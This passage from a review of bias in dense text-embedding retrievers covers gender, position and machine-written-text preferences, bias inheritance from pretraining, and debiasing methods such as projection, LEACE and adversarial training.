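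Newer retrievers have largely caught up with BM25 on this test. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, report accuracies of 72.4% for e5-base, 71.0% for bge-base and 71.2% for BM25. They also gave a DPR model an extra vector for each entity, computed from Wikipedia passages that mention it, which raised accuracy from 56.8% to 69.4%. Randomly initialized vectors raised it to 64.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from marking which entity the text mentions rather than from knowledge about it.

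Some entities remain hard to find. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used related entities as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a church in that style. Each search ranked the church's description among 799 unrelated ones. Contriever put the right entity in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. The failures are systematic, since for eight retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding, the researchers could predict from an entity's vector how often such searches would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. Taghavi and colleagues attribute the failures to training but did not test which stage is responsible.

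This suggests two reasons a rare name could be at a disadvantage on a résumé, where frequency also seems to matter. The backbone may contain little information about the name, or contrastive training may not have led the model to represent unfamiliar names distinctly. More training pairs could fix the second problem without adding to the backbone's information about the name.

### How a gendered word reaches the score

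In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced gender through five small retrievers. They used Grep-BiasIR, a dataset by Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) with 118 gender-neutral queries on topics such as careers and child care. Each query has a relevant and an irrelevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions, which makes 708 documents in total. For the query "how to become ceo", the three versions of the relevant document are about what enables some men, some women or some people to become CEOs. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, covers only two genders and reflects a Western view of stereotypes.

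In all five models, gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions tended to score higher than female ones. The lower scores for gendered versions may be legitimate, since a text about male CEOs answers a general question less well than one about all CEOs, but the gap between male and female versions is harder to justify.

To find out which parts of a model produce these differences, Chen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran two versions of a document through the model and saved the intermediate results. Then they ran the lower-scoring version again, but replaced the output of one component with the saved output from the higher-scoring version. If the score rises, that component carries some of the difference. They measured the effect as

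effect = (s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

where s_low and s_high are the original scores of the two versions and s_patched is the score after the replacement. The denominator keeps pairs with tiny differences from dominating the average. It also means that an effect of 0.5 isn't simply half the gap. If the original scores differ by 1, closing the whole gap gives an effect of 0.71. A related method, path patching, replaces only what one component passes to another, which separates direct effects from indirect ones.

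Replacing a gendered word's vector before the first layer changed the score, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal originates in the input embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. This is true almost by design, because the versions differ only in their gendered words, and swapping the starting vectors amounts to swapping the words. The later layers determine how this difference affects the score, so the result doesn't show that the starting vectors are biased.

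The path patching results are more informative. Attention in each layer consists of several units that work in parallel, called heads. A few heads in the last two layers passed on much of the difference between versions. Heads 3 and 11 in the last layer were the most important, both in the model built on the full BERT and in all three models built on DistilBERT, a smaller version with six layers. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, but DistilBERT's developers started from a copy of some of BERT's layers, so the match suggests that these heads were already suited to the role before contrastive training. This would be evidence that models inherit the heads through which gender affects the score, though not necessarily the preference for male documents. Testing the backbones directly would help, but Chen and colleagues examined only the finished retrievers.

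The researchers confirmed that the heads matter by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. This reduced the score differences, especially between male and female versions, but not the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases, the neutral version shared an extra word with the query, such as "partner" in a query about tall partners.

Chen and colleagues infer that the heads carry both a gender signal and a term-matching signal, which comes from words that the query and document share. The failed reduction is weak evidence for this, because disabling heads that carried the matching signal should have reduced those differences too, unless other parts of the model also carry it. The heads' attention is better evidence, since it gave more weight to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. A dense retriever embeds the document without access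 to the query, so the heads can only emphasize words that people are likely to search for. Ram and colleagues found the same tendency in DPR's passage vectors, where words that also occurred in the question had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.261, compared with 0.030 for all words in the passage.

### Steering and the problem of shared heads

Chen and colleagues then tried to control the scores by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. They computed the average difference between the activations for two versions of a document, such as male and female, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed 100 documents.

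Adding the vector to the input embeddings of gendered words, in either direction, shrank the difference between male and female versions towards zero. This could be useful, but it may just be noise, since a large enough vector could drown out the word's meaning and a random vector of the same length might work equally well. At the late attention heads, however, steering one way favoured female versions and steering the other way favoured male ones.

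The second result offers more control, but the heads also contribute to matching, so changing them could affect search. Suppose the direction for gender and the direction for matching the word "partner" have a cosine of 0.2. Moving a vector by 5 units along the gender direction then also moves it by 1 unit along the matching direction, which could change the results of searches unrelated to gender. Turning the heads off would remove whatever they contribute to matching. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of steering on scores and preferences between versions, so its effect on search quality is unknown.

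It is also uncertain whether the same heads, or any small group of heads, play this role in larger models. The five retrievers have at most 12 layers, and in one of them, MiniLM, the effects were weaker and spread over more heads than in the others. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, also found differences between models when they repeated some of Reichman and Heck's other experiments. For DPR, they confirmed that a probe could pick the right passage about as well from BERT's hidden states as from the retriever's. But in RepLlama, a retriever built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, contrastive training improved the probe's accuracy in the deeper layers by 18% to 22%. Contrastive training also increased the number of strongly active neurons in the middle of DPR's layers, but reduced it in Contriever and RepLlama.

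Small BERT models are therefore a poor guide to where a large model processes gender, or to how much contrastive training changes that processing. They are more reliable for behaviour that researchers have also measured in large models, such as search-by-answer bias. This bias appears in both DPR and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the larger model ranked the usual answer first much more often.

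## Training experiments that trace where a bias comes from

Researchers who train embedding models themselves can change one thing, such as the text pairs, keep everything else the same and see whether a bias changes. With a finished model, they have to infer where the bias came from. If two models share a backbone, a systematic difference between them must come from contrastive training. Training experiments therefore separate inherited from acquired bias more directly than any other method. So far, researchers have mainly used them to study two non-social biases, a preference for information at the start of a document and a preference for machine-written text.

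### When position bias appears

Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed position bias through the training of a single model. They started from T5-base, a small language model from Google, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model filled in missing words in web pages from the MS MARCO collection (8 billion tokens).
2. It had contrastive training on pairs of random excerpts from the same page.
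3. It had contrastive training on MS MARCO's labelled queries and documents.

To look for a bias, the researchers cut documents into ten equal parts and compared the embedding of each part with that of the whole document. After the first training stage, all ten parts were about equally similar to the whole. After the second, similarity fell from the beginning of the document towards the end. After the third, the model ranked a document lower if they moved the relevant passage away from the start, and further training made this worse.

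The labelled data probably explain the third stage, since half of the relevant passages in MS MARCO start within the first 746 characters. The second stage is harder to explain, because the excerpts came evenly from all parts of the page. Coelho and colleagues suggest that web pages often put their main points first, so the opening represents the whole page best. The result for the first stage is also less certain than it looks, because a backbone's hidden states share a large component that could mask real differences between the ten parts.

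### Thirty-two models that differ in where the answers were

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, changed the training data directly. They divided English Wikipedia articles into a beginning, a middle and an end, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one of these parts could answer. They kept a query only if three rerankers each scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than either of the others, and 16% of the 2.9 million queries passed. They used rerankers because embedding models might have introduced the bias under study into the data.

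They drew four training sets of about 41,000 pairs each from these queries. One set had every answer at the beginning of its document, one had every answer in the middle, and one had every answer at the end. The fourth was balanced across the three positions. All four had the same mix of document lengths. The researchers trained eight backbones on each set, for a total of 32 models. The backbones differed in their attention masks, pooling and ways of encoding word order, and one of them, TinyLlama-NoPE, doesn't encode word order explicitly.

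With all eight backbones, the models did best on answers in the position their training data favoured. For answers in the first 100 characters of a text, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 (out of 1) after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends.

Yu and colleagues summarize each model's sensitivity to position as

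sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

where the scores are the model's nDCG@10 for answers in different positions. A model that scores 0.70 in its best position and 0.42 in its worst has a sensitivity of 0.4. The table gives the results on questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia.

| Backbone | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced | Reduction from the worst |
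|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 | 74% |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 | 57% |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 | 80% |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 | 76% |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 | 87% |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 | 85% |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 | 76% |
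| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 | 83% |

Across three benchmarks, training on balanced data reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the other three models, which is often the one trained on ends. Real training data favour beginnings, so the model trained on beginnings is a more realistic comparison. Compared with that model, the reduction ranges from 23% to 87%. The 23% is for Qwen3-0.6B on PosIR, a benchmark with longer documents.

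Balanced training didn't lower average scores on the SQuAD questions by more than 0.007. But on three ordinary BEIR datasets, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345. In two of these datasets, most answers are near the beginning of the text, so a developer who chose a model by its benchmark score would pick the biased one.

The beginning of a Wikipedia article also differs from the rest in content, so Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document. The passage's location explained 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores for two backbones trained on one position, but at most 2% for the balanced models. When they removed BERT's information about word order before training, the preference for beginnings or ends disappeared, although the model could still search. They also tested Qwen3-0.6B on 66,639 Korean questions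 written by people. It had the same preferences as in English, so the style of GPT-4o-mini's queries can't be the cause.

### What remained of the backbones' own tendencies

Before contrastive training, the two ModernBERT backbones slightly favoured early parts of a document, while Qwen3-0.6B, BLOOM and TinyLlama-NoPE favoured the very last part, probably because they use the last token's hidden state as the embedding. The table shows how much Qwen3-0.6B's embedding changed when the researchers deleted one part of a document.

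| Qwen3-0.6B | Beginning deleted | Middle deleted | End deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contrastive training | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| Trained on beginnings | 0.257 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Trained on middles | 0.135 | 0.191 | 0.109 |
| Trained on ends | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.278 |
| Balanced | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

Training on beginnings reversed the backbone's emphasis on the end, and training on ends strengthened it.

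Some positional tendencies persisted after training. The researchers moved the relevant passage through ten positions in a document and measured the document's cosine similarity to the query. For five backbones, the similarity peaked roughly where the answers had been in the training data. GPT-2-medium's peaked at the end of the document even after training on answers at the beginning. BERT's peaked near the middle after training on answers at the end, and TinyLlama-NoPE's peaked at the start after training on answers in the middle. The rankings still followed the training data in all eight cases.

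Training on 41,000 pairs was therefore enough to produce most of the position bias in these models. The rest may come from the backbones' design rather than their pretraining corpora. The largest backbone had only 1.1 billion parameters, and the researchers left out hard negatives to keep the experiment simple, so the result may be less clear for commercial models.

### The preference for machine-written text

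Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human original, even though both contain the same information. This is called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether this bias comes from a particular stage of training. They used two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (Wikipedia passages that answer Google queries), in which every passage has a human version and a version rewritten by Llama 2.

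A search covers both versions at once. The researchers compute nDCG twice for the same ranking, first counting only the human passages as correct (H) and then only the machine-written ones (M). The measure of bias is

relative difference = (H − M) / [ (H + M) / 2 ] × 100

It is positive if the model favours human text and negative if it favours machine-written text, and it can range from −200 to 200. (The paper's formula omits the division by 2, but its figures include it.)

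One version of Contriever was trained only on unlabelled text, by a method like the second stage in Coelho and colleagues' experiment. On SciFact, it ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries and the correct machine-written one first for 22.7%, a relative difference of +19.9%. After further training on MS MARCO, it ranked them first for 24.0% and 31.0% of queries, a relative difference of −25.5%. SciFact has only 300 test queries, so these leads are about 15 and 21 queries, but the preference also reversed on NQ320K, which has 7,830 queries.

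The table gives the relative differences for the first result with different training data. The two AugTriever models had already been trained on automatically generated queries before these experiments.

| Model and test collection | Before labelled data | MS MARCO | Human text from the test collection | Machine-written version of that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
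| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

The last two columns are the best-controlled comparison because they use the same queries and facts and differ only in the wording of the passages. Training on the machine-written version moved the preference towards machine-written text in all eight rows. Synthetic hard negatives had the opposite effect.

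Training on MS MARCO did not always shift rankings towards machine-written text, although Xion and Nejdl write that it does so consistently. In three rows, the model went from a very strong preference for machine-written text to a weaker one or none. Some training runs also damaged the models. On SciFact, AugTriever TQGen+ put the right human passage first for 21.7% of queries before training on MS MARCO and for 3.0% afterwards, so its relative difference of −75.9 depends on about 11 queries.

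### Does the preference come from predictable text?

A rival explanation is that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts well. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models choose probable words. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) reports this preference in retrievers built on pretrained language models. Its mathematical analysis of a simplified model links the loss for predicting masked words to the relevance score. If this is correct, the preference would largely be a side effect of pretraining that retrievers inherit.

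Xion and Nejdl tested whether perplexity drove the preference by reattaching BERT's prediction head to the retrievers, as Ram and colleagues did with DPR. For each query, they checked whether the lower-perplexity version of the passage also had the higher similarity score. If perplexity drove the preference, this should happen well over half the time. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened 42.2% of the time before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards. The other results were also close to or below 50%.

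This is good evidence against the perplexity explanation, particularly because Contriever's preference reversed while the agreement hardly changed. It isn't conclusive, because the head was trained to work with the original BERT and may measure perplexity badly in a retrained model. Random errors in that measurement would push the agreement towards 50%.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile the two findings. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators marked as relevant have lower perplexity (they are more predictable to a language model) than the rest of the collection, and they contain slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to recognize the style of relevant passages will therefore also favour machine-written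 ones, so even a preference for predictable text could come from relevance labels.

The paper compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. It measured preference as the share of human-written passages among the top five results minus the share of machine-written ones, with more weight on higher ranks. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, though not always significantly. General-purpose models and those trained without labels had mixed preferences. The researchers then trained three of the models that had not used labels on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 cases, the preference moved towards machine-written text. In the other eight, the model already favoured machine-written text and came to favour it less. The three models started with quite different preferences and ended with similar, moderate ones, as expected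 if the training pairs determine the result.

Another experiment varied only the negatives. In-batch negatives are relevant passages for other queries, so all the passages being compared have the style of relevant passages, and style does little to distinguish them. A BERT model trained this way had an average preference of −0.023. The average was −0.097 when mined negatives from the whole collection were added, and −0.109 when only mined negatives were used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mined negatives are also harder, and the model trained without them was worse at search, so style may not be the only reason for the difference.

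Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and the similarity score was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in the score. If style causes the bias, the models must mostly respond to stylistic features other than perplexity.

In both studies, the "before" models had already learned from unlabelled pairs but had not yet been trained on labelled data. The experiments show that labelled data can create or reverse the preference. Because neither study tested a backbone before any contrastive training, they don't show how much of the earlier, mixed preferences came from the pretraining corpus.

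### Social bias in classifiers

The closest text experiments on social bias concern classifiers. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that the stereotypes a model learns in pretraining cause harm after it has been trained for a specific task. They used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

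Before training the model to classify biographies by occupation, the researchers measured its bias by comparing the probabilities it gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "She is a nurse." After training, they divided the share of women in an occupation whom the model classified correctly by the same share for men, inferring gender from the pronouns in the biographies. They also tried adding random noise to the pretrained model, applying a method for removing gender from its word vectors, and replacing it with a model that had no pretraining.

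These changes made little difference to bias in the occupation task. Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern. After the researchers reduced the gender bias in the word vectors, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's training biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio between the model's recognition rates for women and men. Removing a bias as large as the pretrained model's bias about nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

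The paper is therefore often read as evidence against inheritance, but one of its experiments supports inheritance. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim", from the training data for the toxicity task. The bias against particular terms then had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern when the model was pretrained, and 0.09 when it was not. The pretrained model also classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The toxicity training data no longer contained that word, so the association must have come from pretraining.

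This fits the prediction from the contrastive loss that an association can survive training if the pairs contain no information about it. The occupation task had thousands of labelled biographies of nurses and surgeons. Embedding models usually train on few comparable pairs, so they should inherit more of this bias than the occupation classifier did. Steed and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to tasks other than classification, or to bias against African American English.

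They also found that giving each occupation equal numbers of men and women in the training data hardly helped. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and got the same result. But when they deleted the 75 common words whose vectors were closest to "he" and "she", bias fell in every occupation. Balancing the numbers leaves those words in place, and the model can learn from them which biographies are about women. Evidence on reducing bias before task training is mixed. Jin and Barbieri (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report that it can reduce bias in later tasks.

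### Bias transfer in CLIP

CLIP models, which place images and captions in one vector space, allow a similar test. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each one to the same generative language model so that the combined system could describe images and answer questions about them. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small network between them.

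Ramos and colleagues then calculated 28 correlations between the CLIP models' biases and those of the combined systems. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and none was statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significant correlations to convergence. The connecting network translates every CLIP model's vectors into a form that suits the same language model, and the average similarity between the ten vector spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

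The study is weak evidence against bias transfer. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test would miss moderate effects. Convergence also depends on the extra network, which a dense retriever doesn't have. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP's biases did affect tasks that used its embeddings unchanged.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025) found that a CLIP model's training data predict its social biases. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased. CLIP's pretraining is itself contrastive, so these biases are acquired rather than inherited, in the sense used for text embedding models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes how a model can learn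 to associate derogatory language with women if many images of women have derogatory captions.

Contrastive training can also add social distinctions to text embeddings. Santhosh and colleagues trained a model on their labelled sentences about Indian stereotypes, and afterwards the model placed sentences that express caste stereotypes in a separate group from sentences that contradict them. They intended this separation, because they wanted a tool for detecting stereotypes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training pairs have the same effect.

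### From position and style to race, gender and dialect

The experiments on position and machine-written text support the conclusion that a fairly small number of training pairs can create or reverse a bias if a feature reliably separates positives from negatives. Because the loss function is the same for every feature, this should also hold for a first name or a dialect.

These results don't show that contrastive training usually removes social biases that a backbone already has. Position bias was easy to change because the backbones started with weak tendencies. In ModernBERT-base, for example, the similarity between a document and its ten parts varied by 0.032 before training and by 0.259 after training on pairs whose answers were at the beginning of the document. Language models learn much stronger associations between gender and occupation. Every pair in Yu and colleagues' data also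 had an answer in some position, so every pair affected position bias. Few ordinary training pairs contain information relevant to a social bias, such as whether a person named Jamal would make a good accountant.

Balancing is also harder for social features than for position. Researchers can move a passage without changing its content, but gender is linked to occupation, hobbies and style, which is probably why equal numbers of men and women didn't help in the classifiers. Race is signaled by hundreds of names, many of them rare, and a training set would need enough pairs for each.

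Dialect is the social feature most like machine-written text, because both affect the style of a whole passage. If annotators mostly mark fluent standard English as relevant, as the perplexity figures for MS MARCO suggest, a retriever could learn to rank dialect documents too low, just as it learns to rank machine-written ones too high. This would be an acquired bias, and choosing negatives with the same style as the positives might reduce it. Nobody seems to have tested this. Tang and colleagues tested dialect in queries, whereas this bias would affect documents.

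The classifier experiment with identity terms is probably the better guide for names, gender and race, which makes inheritance more likely. This is an inference, because that experiment used a different kind of model and a different loss.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed the pretraining corpus of a text embedding model, kept the contrastive training the same, and then measured social bias. That experiment would settle whether the bias is inherited, but only for the bias and models tested.

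The closest experiment is *MultiContrievers* (2024), which applied the same type of contrastive training to 25 versions of BERT that had been trained on the same corpus from different random starting parameters. Contrastive training made information about gender and occupation easier to extract from the vectors. The retrievers also showed gender bias in use, but the paper concludes that their vectors didn't cause it. The results varied considerably with the starting parameters and the order of the training data, so a researcher who compared one model per corpus could easily mistake chance for an effect of the corpus.

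A good design would use two corpora and two sets of pairs. Researchers could take a corpus and exchange male and female names and pronouns in half of its documents, which breaks the link between gender and occupation but leaves most other content alone. They could do the same with the contrastive pairs, then train several models on each of the four combinations. Suppose the gap in similarity to an engineering advert, between identical résumés with a man's and a woman's name, came out like this:

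| | Balanced pairs | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced corpus | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Original corpus | 0.008 | 0.022 |

In this invented example, the corpus causes a gap of 0.008 if the pairs are balanced, but adds only 0.002 if they are unbalanced. The amount of inherited bias would then depend on the pairs, so no single percentage could describe it.

The experiment is feasible at a small scale. Yu and colleagues' 32 training runs took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or six hours on eight. Pretraining takes more computing, but Okada and colleagues pretrained backbones with up to 1 billion parameters. A version that needs less computing could alter the stereotypes in an existing backbone before contrastive training, much as Reichman and Heck overwrote facts in BERT. However, the edit might damage the backbone in other ways, so changing the pretraining corpus would give a clearer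 answer.

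## Attempts to reduce bias and their effect on complete systems

To reduce a bias, researchers change the vectors, the training or the input, then measure the effect on the bias and on search quality. The results help show how a model encodes the bias and what else depends on it. They are weaker evidence of its source, because the same remedy can work whether the model inherited the bias or acquired it.

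### Removing a direction from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who ranked occupations from "she" to "he", also tried to remove the associations they had found. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and calculated the main direction that the differences share. If **g** is a vector of length 1 in this direction, the corrected vector for a word is

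**w**′ = [ **w** − (**w** · **g**) **g** ] / | **w** − (**w** · **g**) **g** |

The dot product **w** · **g** measures how far the word's vector extends in the gender direction. Subtracting the part of the vector in that direction leaves a vector at right angles to **g**, and the division restores its length to 1.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the gender direction **g** is (1, 0), "woman" is (0.8, 0.6), "man" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "woman" and 0 with "man". Subtracting the gender part of "nurse", (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling to unit length. Its cosine with both words is now 0.6. In two dimensions, this would leave every neutral word at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but the real vectors had 300 dimensions, so removing one dimension loses little information.

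The correction did not neutralize words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". It reduced the share of analogies that crowdworkers judged stereotyped from 19% to 6%, and changed scores on three standard tests of word vectors by at most 0.4 points.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender information remained in the corrected vectors. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors and used k-means to sort their corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected vectors predicted the original association of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy.

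The correction makes "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he", but it stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" because their vectors are similar in many other directions. The 92.5% shows that the associations are spread across many directions of the vectors. It doesn't measure how much unfair bias remained, because some of these words belong together for reasons other than gender and the test used only the most strongly associated words.

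### Erasing every linear trace

A later method called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes more. It looks for the matrix P that changes the vectors **x** as little as possible on average while removing their linear relationship to a label c, such as gender or language:

minimize E |P**x** − **x**|², subject to Cov(P**x**, c) = 0

E is the average and Cov is the covariance. For a label with two values, the condition means that both groups have the same average vector afterwards. On the data used to calculate P, no linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the vectors.

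LEACE edits embeddings so that linear classifiers can't recover a concept such as gender, but other classifiers still can. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that gender was still predictable from GloVe vectors with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE. Two stronger methods reduced this to about 53%, close to guessing, but they also lowered a word similarity score from 0.70 to less than 0.60, while LEACE had left it at 0.69.

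The remaining information may affect search less than these figures suggest. For a given query, the dot product is a linear function of the document's vector, so two groups with the same average vector get the same average score for every query. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 can make those average scores differ slightly. The groups can also differ in how spread out their scores are, and therefore in how many of their members reach the top ten.

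### What source and language do to clusters

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to whole documents. Their opening example is a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and bill summaries by topic. K-means instead tends to produce groups that are mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries, because the two differ so much in style.

One study tested ten embedding models on texts with known topics. For a collection that mixed bill summaries with newspaper articles, it measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Erasing information about the source from the embeddings raised purity for every model, for example from 0.380 to 0.549 for GIST-small.

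They also searched for pairs of summaries of the same court case in different languages or from different publishers. The table shows how often the matching summary ranked first.

| Summaries | Feature erased | Embedding model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | multilingual E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | Nomic-v2 | 60.0% | 76.5% |
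| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Language | multilingual E5-large | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | multilingual E5-small | 39.8% | 75.2% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | GIST-large | 30.5% | 41.4% |

In the first row, the model had already represented the content well enough to find most of the matches, but the difference between languages had obscured it. The gains were largest where the vectors varied most along a single direction (a correlation of 0.79). For German and French summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

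Fan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training explains why texts from different sources stay separated. Developers often fill each batch with texts from a single source, so the loss rarely compares texts from different sources and does little to bring them together. Like the argument for inheritance, this explanation depends on training stopping well short of the minimum loss. It doesn't show whether the separation began in pretraining.

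Erasure did not reduce scores on the unrelated MTEB tasks tested. But it needs a label for each document, and it did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a few articles. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work with mixed results in multilingual retrieval, and suggest that erasure may work better on pairs of documents than on short queries.

Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested methods that don't need labels. One groups the embeddings with k-means, then uses LEACE to erase information about the groups. On Swiss summaries in three languages, it matched LEACE with the true labels, because the groups were in effect the languages. On US cases from three sources, it left more information about the source than LEACE with the true labels did, although retrieval was nearly as good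 (the match was in the top ten 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0%). Methods like this are unlikely to find the effect of a first name in a long résumé, since a name rarely causes the largest differences between documents.

### How erasing gender could create a gap

Fan and colleagues warn that LEACE can add bias of its own if the erased feature is related to the content, as gender is to occupation. Suppose that each person's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. Half the people are engineers, and 80% of the engineers and 20% of the nurses are men. LEACE then gives these results:

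| Person | Before | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Female engineer | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The averages for men and women are now both zero, as LEACE requires. But an engineering advert at (1, 0), which had a dot product of 1 with every engineer, now has a dot product of 1.6 with female engineers and 0.4 with male engineers. Because most engineers in the data are men, LEACE had to lower the first coordinate of male engineers and raise that of female engineers to make the averages equal.

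A developer could avoid this by calculating P from copies of the same résumés under men's and women's names. Gender would then be unrelated to occupation in the data, and LEACE would remove only the second number. *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (2024) applies a similar idea during training. It uses a language model to help create the data and trains the embedding model to keep texts with the same content equally distant from each group. The paper reports that the embeddings were fairer and remained useful for other tasks.

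### Mean correction and another meaning of "bias"

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2026) use nearly the same formula as Bolukbasi and colleagues for a different purpose. They average a model's embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and call the result, **μ**, the model's bias. They then remove each embedding's component along **μ** and scale the remainder to length 1.

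"Bias" here means an offset that all text embeddings share, not favouring one group over another. Contrastive training doesn't always remove the shared component of a backbone's hidden states, and the remaining offset can be large. In one E5 model, the offset **μ** has a length of 0.85, so the average cosine between two random sentences is 0.85², or about 0.72.

Removing it had little effect on the five models that Ren and colleagues examined closely, changing their average benchmark scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. A more aggressive correction, which makes the vectors vary equally in all directions, lowered all five scores, by up to 5.18 points. The researchers measured only benchmark performance, so it is unknown whether the correction affects gaps between social groups.

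### Retraining and what it costs

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) applied it to small BERT rerankers. A second network learns to predict from the reranker's internal vector whether the query and passage contain an unbalanced mix of gendered words. The reranker learns both to score relevance and to make those predictions fail.

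The researchers used 215 queries that should have gender-neutral results, such as "how important is a governor?" For that query, the original reranker's second result used "he" for the governor, and adversarial training moved that passage to eighth place. Their fairness score is highest when the top passages contain few gendered words or a balanced mix of them.

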